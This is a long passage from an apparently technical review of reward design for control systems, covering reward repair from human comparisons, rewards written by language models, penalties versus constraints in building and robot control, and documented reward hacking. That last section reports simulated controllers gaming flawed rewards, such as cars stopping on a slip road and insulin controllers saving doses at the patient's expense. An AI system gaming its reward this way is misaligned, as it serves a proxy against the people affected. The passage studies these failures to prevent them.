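Many corrections would fit the same comparisons. In the winter example, the written reward gives steering −6 and resting −7, but a person prefers resting. The correction can lower the reward for steering or raise the reward for resting, in either case by more than 1. The training procedure favours lowering the reward for steering, because it penalises any correction to the preferred record. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Both penalties shrink as more such pairs accumulate, so that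 the correction can also fix any other errors in the written reward.

This preference matters because if a procedure raises the reward for whatever the reference controller did, the resulting controller imitates the reference controller. For example, in a grid world where the task was to water tomatoes, the controller learned without the two penalties to visit the tomatoes the reference controller visited and neglected the others.

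The study used four simulated tasks whose written rewards lead to bad behaviour. The insulin reward, for example, puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

| Task | Records from each controller | Comparisons per round | Steps per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 19 | 361 | 100 |
| Merging traffic | 19 | 361 | 300 |
| Dosing insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 1,920 |
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | 79 | 6,241 | 192 |

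Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the repair method with five alternatives. Two learned a reward from scratch, one of them while keeping the controller close to the reference. Two learned a correction without the new penalties, one of them with the same restriction on the controller. The last used no comparisons and kept a controller trained on the written reward close to the reference.

The repair method matched or beat all five alternatives on every task and always ended up better than the reference controller. After two rounds it was well ahead on three tasks. On the traffic task, learning from scratch did equally well. With nine repetitions, the repair method was significantly better than every alternative at some stage on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than it once the comparisons began.

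A reference controller that acted at random worked about as well as a sensible one. The written reward mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a random reward in the tomato task, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance. These results support the idea that a flawed reward still contains useful information about the goal.

However, a program judged these records instead of people, because thousands of expert judgements would have cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a single round of the insulin task would take 25 hours. The program chose between records using the true reward, with some random noise in its choices. Doubling the noise in the tomato task made the resulting controller worse. At that level, a choice that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

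The method can also stop too early. Once the controller beats the reference and the reward ranks the two correctly, new comparisons give little reason to change anything, even if a third behaviour would be better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the controller is at least as good as the reference when it stops changing. The proof assumes error-free judgements and comparisons of every possible pair of records.

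### Rewards written by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an easier source of missing knowledge because their training text covers batteries, power grids and other things a designer might forget. In *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025), the hand-written reward for a communications drone counted energy use. A language model's version added a term for the drone's position, which affects how much energy the system needs.

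The first draft of a reward is seldom good enough for safety. In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a language model write penalties for breaking the voltage and line limits of a local power grid. The early penalties often failed to prevent unsafe actions, so the researchers gave the model the training and test results after each round and had it revise the penalties.

*Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that a language model judged by the size of the reward may inflate the coefficients, so its method feeds back measures of the task itself, such as completion time. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model derives the performance measures as well as the reward. This performed at least as well as Eureka, an earlier system that needs more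 information from people. But if the task description leaves out the battery, both the reward and the measures used to test it may leave it out too.

A language model can also shift the safe band by an amount the designer didn't choose. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts a language model to write code that labels situations safe or unsafe. According to the prompt, the code should be "a little more conservative" and may count near-violations as unsafe. If a room's minimum temperature were 20 °C, the language model would determine whether the penalty starts at 20.1 or 21 °C.

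Two studies measured safety alongside cost or speed. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to set the output and voltage of a power grid's generators every hour. The basic reward charged for generation costs and broken limits. In a second version, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored some of the controller's decisions against rules written in ordinary language. In a third, a human expert corrected doubtful scores. The study tried each version on standard test grids with 30 and 118 connection points:

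| Training reward | Cost, 30 points | Limits broken | Cost, 118 points | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 577 | 7.41% | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| With language model | 555 | 4.26% | 142,000 | 9.33% |
| With model and expert | 613 | 2.53% | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the small grid, the language model reduced both costs and violations. The expert's corrections cut violations by a further 41% but raised costs by 10%. The corrections were needed because the language model sometimes underrated severe violations. On the large grid, the language model's effect on violations was much smaller than the variation between test days. Tu and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed and tested it on ten days, so even the larger differences are uncertain. No version came close to keeping the grid within all its limits.

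Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, used language models to score the actions of a simulated car on a motorway. The prompt put avoiding collisions first but also called for a speed of about 30 metres per second when safe. These are the results after the longer of two training periods:

| Training reward | Trips without a collision | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
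| Simulator's reward only | 89% | 26.8 |
| Plus Gemma3-12B's score | 95% | 22.3 |
| Plus Qwen3-14B's score | 91% | 23.2 |
| Average with Gemma3-12B's score | 99% | 22.6 |
| Average with Qwen3-14B's score | 57% | 27.8 |

With the same prompt and the same averaging formula, changing the language model lowered the share of trips without a collision from 99% to 57%. A designer who lets a language model score behaviour therefore also adopts the way it weighs speed against safety, and can learn what that is only by testing. The slow cars' record may also overstate how safely they drove, because faster traffic pulled away and left them with fewer cars to hit. Both language models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and larger ones may follow the instruction about speed better.

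Supporters of the approach accept that it needs checks. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) acknowledges that language models can write plausible but unsafe rewards, and proposes safe templates, a second model as critic, extensive simulation and human approval. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose the form of the rules for a four-legged robot, and the researchers use recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in those rules and remove any rules the experts regularly break. The researchers have tried this only in simulation.

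For buildings, the numbers can also come from published comfort standards. *PIRS* (2026) objects that rewards from language models are not guaranteed to match such standards, and builds its comfort term directly from one.

### Slow failures, loopholes and the price of caution

Studies that learn from comparisons commonly show people short clips, which can hide a slow failure. In a one-hour clip of the winter flight at dusk, steering would look better because the balloon stays in range and its battery doesn't run flat until much later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use complete records for every task except insulin, where each record covers a third of an episode. But judging a whole flight doesn't identify the decision that spoiled it, so the correction is harder to learn.

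Rare excursions are harder still to catch. Suppose a controller lets a house freeze on one day in 200, and people see 39 of its days in each round. Each round has only an 18% chance of including a day when the house froze. Comparing those 39 days with 39 reference days gives 1,521 answers, but they all concern the same 78 days, so more comparisons of the same records don't help. The designer has to find more informative records, for instance by simulating cold spells or picking out the days when the battery was lowest.

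Controllers can also exploit a learned reward. In the tomato task, a reward learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons gave the controller credit for entering any square with a tomato, so the controller stayed on one square and left the rest dry. The repair method avoided this, but its insulin controller got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new controller for the same length of time as in those rounds, which makes it less likely to find a loophole but does not remove the loophole.

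In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI researchers suggest that a little human feedback might have stopped an agent in a boat-racing game from circling for points instead of finishing the race. But they also warn that a learned reward may give high scores to behaviour that serves no real goal.

If a flat battery turned out to be harmless, the cautious choice of resting after midnight would put the balloon outside the radius for three extra hours per flight and gain only 2 kWh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. They propose using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. In the balloon example, the designer could settle the choice between b = 0 and b = 10 by reliably answering whether three hours with a flat battery are worse than three more hours out of range. *Active Inverse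 Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea of follow-up questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines it with cautious planning.

Questions help only if the true goal is among the candidates. If the program doesn't record battery charge, or anything that varies with it, no set of weights can penalise a flat battery. The inference also assumes that the written reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the setting it was designed for. The insulin reward produces poor care even in the simulator meant for training, so inverse reward design would treat the neglect of the patient as evidence of what the designer wanted. A lower β would give the written reward less weight as evidence, but this would also reduce what could be learned from the parts that were correct.

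Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard their method as an answer to this problem, because people can reject the behaviour even in the setting for which the designer wrote the reward. A designer also doesn't have to leave every requirement to inference. Tu and colleagues kept explicit penalties for the grid's physical limits and used the language model only to add to them. An insulin controller could have a fixed minimum for blood glucose, while patients' comparisons determine how to weigh outcomes above it.

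## Whether a penalty and a constraint produce different controllers

Theory predicts that a large enough linear penalty and a hard limit give the same controller for a simple heated room. It also predicts that they can give very different controllers in other problems, such as the cosine example, where no penalty weight selects the best permitted option. Experiments can show which case a real heating system or robot resembles.

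In the most direct test so far, Liebeskind and colleagues tried both a weighted penalty and a constraint with each of three control methods. Earlier comparisons had usually paired each method with only one of these formulations, so a difference in energy use could have come from the method or the formulation.

### A heat pump in Brussels

The simulated house has a 15 kW heat pump and underfloor heating. Every 15 minutes the controller sets how hard the compressor runs. The safe band is centred on 22.5 °C. It extends 0.5 to 3 degrees either side when the family is at home and 3 to 10 degrees when the house is empty. The simulator draws new widths for every episode, so a controller can't memorise one band.

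Two of the methods, SAC and DDPG, train a neural network by trial and error. The third, model predictive control, uses a model of the building and a weather forecast to find the best plan for the next 24 hours. It carries out the first 15 minutes of that plan, then plans again.

Each method had a penalised version, run at every weight in the sweep from 0.02 to 2, and a constrained version. The constrained learners used an adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a budget of zero excursion. The constrained planner used a fixed weight of 1,000, which is above the threshold for an exact penalty. For every learning algorithm and weight, the researchers trained five controllers from different random seeds, each on about 34 simulated years. They tested the controllers on three two-week periods that they had not used for training or for choosing the training settings. The averages below are in kWh for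 the whole house, converted from the researchers' energy figures.

| Controller | Energy per two weeks (kWh) | Excursion (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 480 | 59.1 |
| Planner, weight 2 | 415 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 405 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 409 | 14.3 |
| Planner, constrained | 442 | 4.3 |
| SAC, constrained | 540 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, constrained | 530 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 595 | 3.8 |
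| DDPG, weight 100 | 543 | 5.2 |

Compared with a penalty weight of 2, the constraint raised energy use by 7% for the planner, 33% for SAC and 30% for DDPG, and cut excursions by 33%, 43% and 11%, respectively. At a weight of 2, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

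That conclusion fits a weight of 2 better than the constrained controllers. Both constrained learners used at least 20% more energy than the constrained planner and still had more degree-hours outside the band. Since the planner kept closer to the band with only 7% more energy, most of the learners' extra 30% can't have been needed to meet a stricter requirement. The planner had better information, though, including exact forecasts of the heat given off indoors and estimates of the temperatures inside the walls and floor. Different algorithms can also produce different results at moderate weights, as with the two controllers that Ziadi and colleagues trained on the same reward.

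Avoiding one more degree-hour took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh at weights from about 0.05 to 0.4, the range where the weight matters most. Between weights of 0.375 and 2, it took up to 6.5 kWh. Going from a weight of 2 to the constrained version took 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided for the planner, 25 for SAC and 75 for DDPG, so the energy needed rose roughly a hundredfold overall. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 was still worthwhile for the learners, because it cut their excursions to about a seventh and increased energy use by 5–9%.

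At the lowest weights, the controllers left the heating off, which led to 2,390 degree-hours of excursion. The planner began heating at a weight between 0.07 and 0.107, and the learners began at lower weights. The planner's threshold is probably higher because it looks 24 hours ahead and gives no value to heat left in the house after that. The same weight can therefore produce different controllers even when the formulation is the same.

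### Why the constraint became a large weight

No controller could have met the constraint, because a period could begin with the house already outside the band. With a budget of zero, updates could only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged, and it reached its upper limit of 100 in all ten constrained training runs.

The constrained learners' weight therefore climbed to 100, while the largest weight in the sweep was 2. The 30–33% difference compares those two weights. The researchers had chosen the upper limit of 100, and a different limit could have changed the energy use. The exact weight mattered much less for the planner, whose energy use changed by only 0.7% when its weight was raised from 100 to 1,000.

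Liebeskind and colleagues compared a penalty with a constraint by training penalised learners at a fixed weight of 100. With DDPG, the penalised controller had less than half the excursion of the constrained one and used 2.5% more energy, a difference within the variation between random seeds. With SAC, the constrained controller used 9% less energy than the penalised one but had twice the excursion.

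Some of these differences may come from how the researchers searched for training settings. For the constrained learners, they searched for the settings that used the least energy while producing no more excursion than the standard controller, which is a lenient test. For the learners with a weight of 100, they searched for the settings with the lowest weighted total, in which excursions count heavily.

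The experiment gives little support to the claim that penalties and constraints differ in kind. When no excursion is allowed, the constraint acts as a very large penalty, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. But a budget of zero can't test the case where the two should differ most, which is a limit that allows some excursion and that the controller can meet. With such a limit, the multiplier could settle at a finite value.

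### A limit the controller can meet

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, set limits of this kind for the same simulated house. Every 15 minutes, their planner adds the permitted excursion to a running total and subtracts the actual one. The planner can widen its temperature bounds by up to a degree to save energy when the total is positive, and it tightens them when the total is negative.

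With a budget that allowed an average excursion of 0.08 degrees outside the band, the planner averaged 0.079 over 20 simulations with different sensor noise and forecast errors. With a budget of 0.2 degrees, it averaged 0.198. Shi and Jones also tried six weights in an ordinary planner with a penalty, which reached similar combinations of energy and excursion and used slightly less energy for the same excursion. The result was much easier to predict with the budget, because with a fixed weight the excursion varied more between simulations and did not change in proportion to the weight.

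The account also keeps working after installation, unlike a learner's multiplier. In three six-day trials in an occupied Swiss house, average excursions stayed close to or below the budget. In simulations with the noisiest sensors and worst forecasts, however, excursions averaged only 0.17 degrees against a budget of 0.2, because the planner could not widen its bounds any further.

### Moving to buildings the designer has not seen

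A penalty weight that reproduces a constraint in one building may be too small in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, using simulated commercial buildings from a competition. The competition's score weights comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each, and lower scores are better.

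The first comparison was between planners that differed only in how they treated the comfort band. On 30 training scenarios, planners with penalty weights of 10,000 and 100,000 scored within 0.2% of the one with a constraint. A weight of 3,000 gave more than six times as much discomfort, and at 1,000 the planner almost abandoned the band. On 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000, which had been the best in training, scored 3.9% worse than the constraint on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. The weight of 3,000 scored nearly five times as badly. Only the weight of 100,000 still matched the constraint.

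The Lagrange multiplier varies with the building and climate. To allow for this, a designer can set the penalty far above any likely multiplier, but it then produces the same controller as the constraint.

The constraint loses its advantage when comfort is worth less than the resource used to maintain it. Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with smaller comfort weights. At weights below about 0.15, a suitable penalty did better than the constraint, and at 0.006 it did 28% better. This fits the distinction Ramirez and colleagues draw between preferences and real requirements.

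Chen and colleagues then trained controllers with PPO in three ways. The first used the competition's fixed penalty, and the second adjusted a multiplier. The third used a projection, a safety filter that replaces each action with the nearest one that a model predicts will stay in the band. The table shows the average loss per step in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

| Training method | 50,000 steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps |
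|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 (21.9) | 48.7 (10.1) | 47.1 (21.2) |
| Adjusted multiplier | 93.2 (21.3) | 37.8 (0.6) | 28.0 (1.6) |
| Projection | 61.4 (0.14) | 40.0 (0.12) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The fixed comfort weight was nearly four times the multiplier the researchers estimated from their planners. A perfect optimiser would therefore have kept to the band with the fixed penalty too, but PPO did not learn to. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak because all the zones in a building shared one reward. By the end of training, the adjusted multiplier had made the comfort signal 50 to 60 times as strong. The projection kept to the band from the start but used more and more energy late in training, for reasons the researchers have not identified.

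These results show that two formulations with the same best policy can still lead to different trained controllers, but not that adjusting the multiplier caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not train a controller with a fixed weight 50 times as large, and in the Brussels house a controller with a large fixed weight kept to the band at least as well as one with a multiplier. Each method also had only two long runs.

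On the competition's hidden buildings, the planner scored about 0.0118 with either formulation, while the three PPO controllers scored between 0.035 and 0.059. The choice of algorithm mattered far more than the formulation in this test, whereas Liebeskind and colleagues found the reverse at a weight of 2.

### Robots with a limit on energy or tilt

Some robotics researchers reverse the usual arrangement by limiting use of the scarce resource and maximising task performance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECO* with a 70-centimetre humanoid robot. When the real robot walked at about 0.12 m/s, its motors used an average of 1.75 W under the controller trained with an energy limit and 3.91 W under the one trained with an energy penalty. The researchers had tried nine penalty weights in simulation, where small weights barely reduced energy use and large ones made the robot fall.

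However, the two versions differed in more than their treatment of energy. The constrained version also set a limit for gait symmetry, while the penalised version gave it a fixed weight. An energy limit in joules is easier to interpret than a weight, but Huang and colleagues still had to tune it, trying five values from 20 to 100 joules per 24-second episode.

A larger study, *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026), tested three simulated underwater vehicles on four tasks each. Controllers with a power budget used the least power in all twelve cases, 14–65% less than controllers trained on the task alone. A fixed reward for saving effort *increased* power use in six of the twelve. But this study has a more serious problem than the previous one, because the reward depended on the size of the commands sent to the thrusters,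 while the budget applied to electrical power in watts. The budget's advantage may have come from measuring power directly rather than from being a constraint. A fair test would compare the budget with a penalty on electrical power, using several penalty weights.

A well-tuned penalty can also be safer than an adjusted multiplier while the controller is still learning. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk without tilting more than 0.2 radians, or about 11°. With a tuned fixed penalty, the robot broke the limit three times in 25,000 steps, while with a standard multiplier method it tilted by about 20°. They suggest that such methods react too slowly because a multiplier that starts near zero needs several updates to become large enough.

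The paper's own method recalculates the weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limit. With it, the robot broke the limit once in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 m/s, compared with about 0.3 m/s under the fixed penalty. The best result came from a reward whose weights depend on the situation, which doesn't clearly belong to either side of the dispute.

### Where the building results may not apply

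In the Brussels house, each additional degree-hour took more of the resource to avoid than the last, so the trade-off frontier was convex and some weight could select almost any point on it. Equipment that runs only at full power or off may have a frontier with gaps or concave stretches, where no weight selects the policies in between.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no choice of weights is enough. The example can be restated with a drone that has a base and two sites to watch. The drone can fly from the base to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at base. Tossing a coin at every choice achieves this, with a third of the time spent in each place.

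Suppose instead that each step at base earns 1, and each step at the two sites earns a and b:

- If a is larger than b, the best policy never visits the second site. If b is larger, it never visits the first.
- If a and b are equal and below 1, the drone spends half its time at base, which is too much.
- If they are equal and above 1, it stays at the first site it reaches.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so training has no reason to find the right one.

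Ordinary multiplier methods fail too, because at each stage they train on one of these weighted rewards. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the policy observe the multipliers and continuing to update them during operation. When the drone visits a site too rarely, that site's multiplier rises until the drone goes there. They prove that this method meets the limits in the long run and earns close to the maximum reward.

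This is compatible with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that the weighted and constrained problems have the same frontier, though only approximately when a neural network represents the policy. A weight can select the right segment of the frontier while all the policies on that segment score equally. In the earlier house example, updating the multiplier during operation would switch between controllers B and D, and there would be cold days whenever D ran.

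There is also little evidence about rare disasters. The three Brussels test periods cover 42 days, so a failure that occurs on one day in 1,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing. All the weather came from a single year, so the 34 simulated years of training contained no colder winter. The excursion measure was linear, so it gave no extra weight to severe cold. Similar averages for a penalty and a constraint are therefore weak evidence about which better prevents frozen pipes or low blood glucose.

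The Brussels comparison used exact forecasts and took the planner's model from the same simulator that tested it, so it left out errors that occur with real equipment. Forecast errors could affect the two formulations differently, because a controller with a very large penalty weight has to heat more as a precaution.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with a limit that a good controller can meet, such as an average of 6 degree-hours a day in the Brussels house. Researchers would train a constrained learner until its multiplier settled, then train a second learner with the multiplier's final value as a fixed penalty weight. Both would need the same training settings, the same rule for choosing between runs and enough random seeds to detect a difference of a few per cent. A third learner could receive the day's running total as an input and be penalised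 only for degree-hours above 6.

The tests should cover several winters not used in training, including a severe one, and the results should include the worst day as well as the average. If the first two learners performed equally well, the constraint would be useful mainly as a way to find the weight. If the constrained learner did better, adjusting the weight during training would itself be useful. Repeating the test on a heater that can only be off or at full power would show whether the fixed weight jumps past the limit when the frontier is no longer convex.

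## How controllers have gamed these rewards

A controller can game a penalty or a constraint, because both depend on formulas and measurements that may match the goal only in the situations the designer tested. Most documented cases come from simulators, and in many, researchers wrote the flawed reward on purpose. These cases show how gaming happens but provide little evidence of how often it happens in working equipment.

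### A flat reward inside the band

In *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, simulated balloons exploited the flat part of a reward. The researchers began with the step reward that Loon and the 2023 study of ballast-limited balloons had used, which is the same everywhere within 50 km of the target. They then trained a second controller on a reward that rises towards the centre. For a balloon d km from the target, the two rewards inside the radius are

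step reward = 1

sloped reward = (1 − tanh(d/20 − 3)) / 2

where tanh is a function that climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. Outside the radius both follow Loon's formula, which starts at 0.4 and fades with distance.

| Distance from target | Step reward | Sloped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1 | 1.00 |
| 25 km | 1 | 0.97 |
| 40 km | 1 | 0.88 |
| Just inside 50 km | 1 | 0.73 |
| Just outside 50 km | 0.4 | 0.4 |

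The controller trained on the step reward flew around the edge of the region instead of across it. Half the circumference is 157 km and the diameter is 100 km, so a balloon that follows the edge stays inside longer at the same speed. It also risks leaving the region whenever the wind shifts slightly.

The researchers trained both controllers on 5,000 simulated flights with winds from November 2022 to January 2023, then tested them on winds from February 2023.

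| | Step reward | Sloped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside per flight, end of training | about 45 | about 45 |
| Steps inside per flight, unseen weather | 14.11 | 23.20 |
| Flights that reached the region, unseen weather | 29% | 49% |

Dividing the steps by the share of flights that reached the region gives about 49 steps per arriving flight for the step reward and 47 for the sloped one. Nearly all of the difference in unseen weather therefore came from balloons that never arrived. A balloon that aims for the edge can miss the region if the wind differs slightly from what the controller learned to expect, while one that aims for the centre has up to 50 km to spare. The slope also helped in good conditions. When the researchers searched for the best launch place and time on each day, the controller trained on the sloped reward stayed inside for 84 to 90 steps, compared with 68 to 70 for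 the other.

The researchers call the edge-following reward hacking, but it seems closer to overfitting. The goal was time within 50 km, and both controllers achieved it equally well on the training weather. The edge-following controller seems to have learned a strategy that depended on particular winds. The study also trained only one controller per reward, so chance may explain part of the gap.

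The designers fixed the problem by changing the shape of the reward, which supports the view that one well-chosen reward can be enough. Replacing the reward with a 50 km constraint would not have fixed it, because the constraint also treats every point inside the limit alike. A stricter limit, such as 40 km, would be another way to build in a margin.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy reward could lead a controller astray. Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

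J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In one of their examples, the true reward falls smoothly on either side of a best point, and the proxy is a step function, much like a safe-band reward.

A proxy reward for room heating can also give a higher score to the controller that leaves occupants less comfortable. Suppose the occupants' comfort is 1 at 21.5 °C, 0.6 at 20 °C and 0.5 at 19.5 °C, while the proxy is 1 at or above 20 °C and 0 below it. A controller that always holds 20 °C scores 1 on the proxy and 0.6 on comfort. A controller that spends half its time at 21.5 °C and half at 19.5 °C averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.75 on comfort.

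Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and his co-authors imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, though it scores some outcomes equally when the owner prefers one. Rewarding only the attic does reverse the ranking, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Equal weights can also mislead. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a reward of 1 per room scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

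Their main theorem is that such harmless simplifications disappear once the designer considers every policy, including those that act partly at random. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the goal does and those that score every policy the same. Part of the argument needs only a best controller and a worst controller on which both rewards agree:

1. Mix the two by choosing the best controller with some probability at the start of each run and the worst one otherwise.
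2. Take any third controller. Suppose the goal rates it equal to a mixture with a 60% chance of the best controller, and the proxy rates it equal to a mixture with a 70% chance.
3. Consider the mixture with a 65% chance. It is better than the third controller according to the goal and worse according to the proxy, so the pair is hackable.

The proxy is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every controller, which means that the two rewards give the same ranking. The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike. For such a list, there is provably some unhackable proxy that neither copies the goal's ranking exactly nor scores every policy the same. A designer choosing among four tested heating controllers can compare each pair under both rewards.

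Almost every practical band penalty is hackable by this standard. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition also counts a reward as hackable if it underrates excellent behaviours, even ones that training would never find. A designer therefore can't use the definition to judge which of two imperfect rewards is more dangerous.

### The wrong weight, measure or scope

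For evidence on what training actually finds, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the video game *Riverraid*. They classify the flaws as follows:

- **Wrong weight:** the reward contains the right quantities but misjudges their importance, as when a heating reward charges too much for energy.
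- **Wrong measure:** the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same aim, such as air temperature in place of comfort.
- **Wrong scope:** the reward covers only some of the places or times that matter, such as comfort during working hours.

In five of the nine cases, training on the flawed reward lowered the score on the intended goal. In four of those five, the score dropped suddenly as the researchers made the neural network larger.

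| Flaw | Rewards tested | Goal score fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong reward weights did the least damage in these nine examples, even though researchers who work on buildings spend much of their effort on weights. The examples were hand-picked and are too few to show that wrong weights do the least damage in general.

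One of the sudden drops happened where a side road joins a motorway. The learned policy controlled some of the cars, and the rest drove as people do. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. For example, suppose 20 motorway cars drive at 25 m/s if nobody merges, and all 21 cars drive at 22 m/s if the waiting car joins them. Average speed is 23.8 m/s with one car stationary and 22 m/s after a merge, so blocking the slip road earns a higher reward even though one driver never arrives.

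If a building reward averages temperature excursions over all zones but penalizes total energy use, the controller may leave a badly insulated room cold. The more zones there are, the less one cold room affects the average, while the energy needed to heat that room stays the same.

A limit on how long any one car may wait would have prevented the blocked slip road, which is a reason to set such requirements as constraints instead of putting them in the reward. But the designer would have had to think of that limit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this objection to constrained training in general in *Correlated Proxies*, arguing that it shifts the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints and weights.

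In the pandemic simulator, the flawed reward included public health and the economy but left out political backlash against restrictions. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but might have provoked public unrest.

### Saving insulin at the patient's expense

The insulin case is closest to keeping a quantity in a safe band, but the studies differ on which quantity is the goal. Pan and colleagues trained the controller on a measure of health risk and judged it by the expected cost to a patient who pays for treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood glucose but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. At those prices, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra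 units. The paper's summary table lists lower health risk as the objective, but the text clearly makes cost the goal.

Later studies by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reverse the roles, making the patient's health the goal and using a written reward that overemphasizes the cost of insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired this reward with people's comparisons. The reversed case is the clearer warning for designers because no patient would want a controller that saves insulin while blood glucose leaves the healthy range, whereas a patient with good insurance might be happy with the expensive treatment in the original experiment.

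Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a definition of reward hacking that is less strict than a single reversed ranking. It starts from a base policy, such as the controller already in use, and has two parts:

- A reward is a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

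The correlation requirement excludes absurd rewards, such as one that penalises comfort. The comparison with the base policy excludes mediocre controllers that still improve slightly on the old one. A learned controller that switches the heating off to save energy has hacked its reward if the old thermostat served the occupants better overall.

In all five environments they tested, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but optimising the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. Pan and colleagues had similarly found that, in most of their environments, the two scores stayed positively correlated even in the trained controllers, though less strongly than early in training. So a designer who finds that the written reward tracks comfort well under the old thermostat can't assume it will under a new controller.

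### Staying close to a trusted controller

Optimisation weakens the correlation by leading the controller into situations that were rare under the base policy. The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is to subtract a penalty that grows as the new controller's situations and actions diverge from those of the base policy. The measure of divergence, called χ² (chi-squared), is

χ² = sum of (new share − old share)² / old share

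where a share is the fraction of time, with later times discounted, that the controller spends in a given situation taking a given action. Dividing by the old share makes unfamiliar situations count heavily. Suppose a patient's glucose is dangerous 1% of the time under the base policy, and consider only whether it is dangerous or not. Raising this to 2% gives a χ² of 0.01, while raising it to 20% gives 3.65.

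The researchers prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

where r is the correlation under the base policy. Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25, the controller must improve on the true reward by at least 0.125. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the controller might be worse than the base policy. The bound assumes that the new controller never enters a situation or takes an action there that the base policy completely avoids.

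Limiting only how much each action differs from the base policy's, as developers commonly do when training chatbots, gives weaker protection. A controller may give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over several hours the differences add up and the patient's glucose can leave the healthy range.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, with higher numbers better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

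| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

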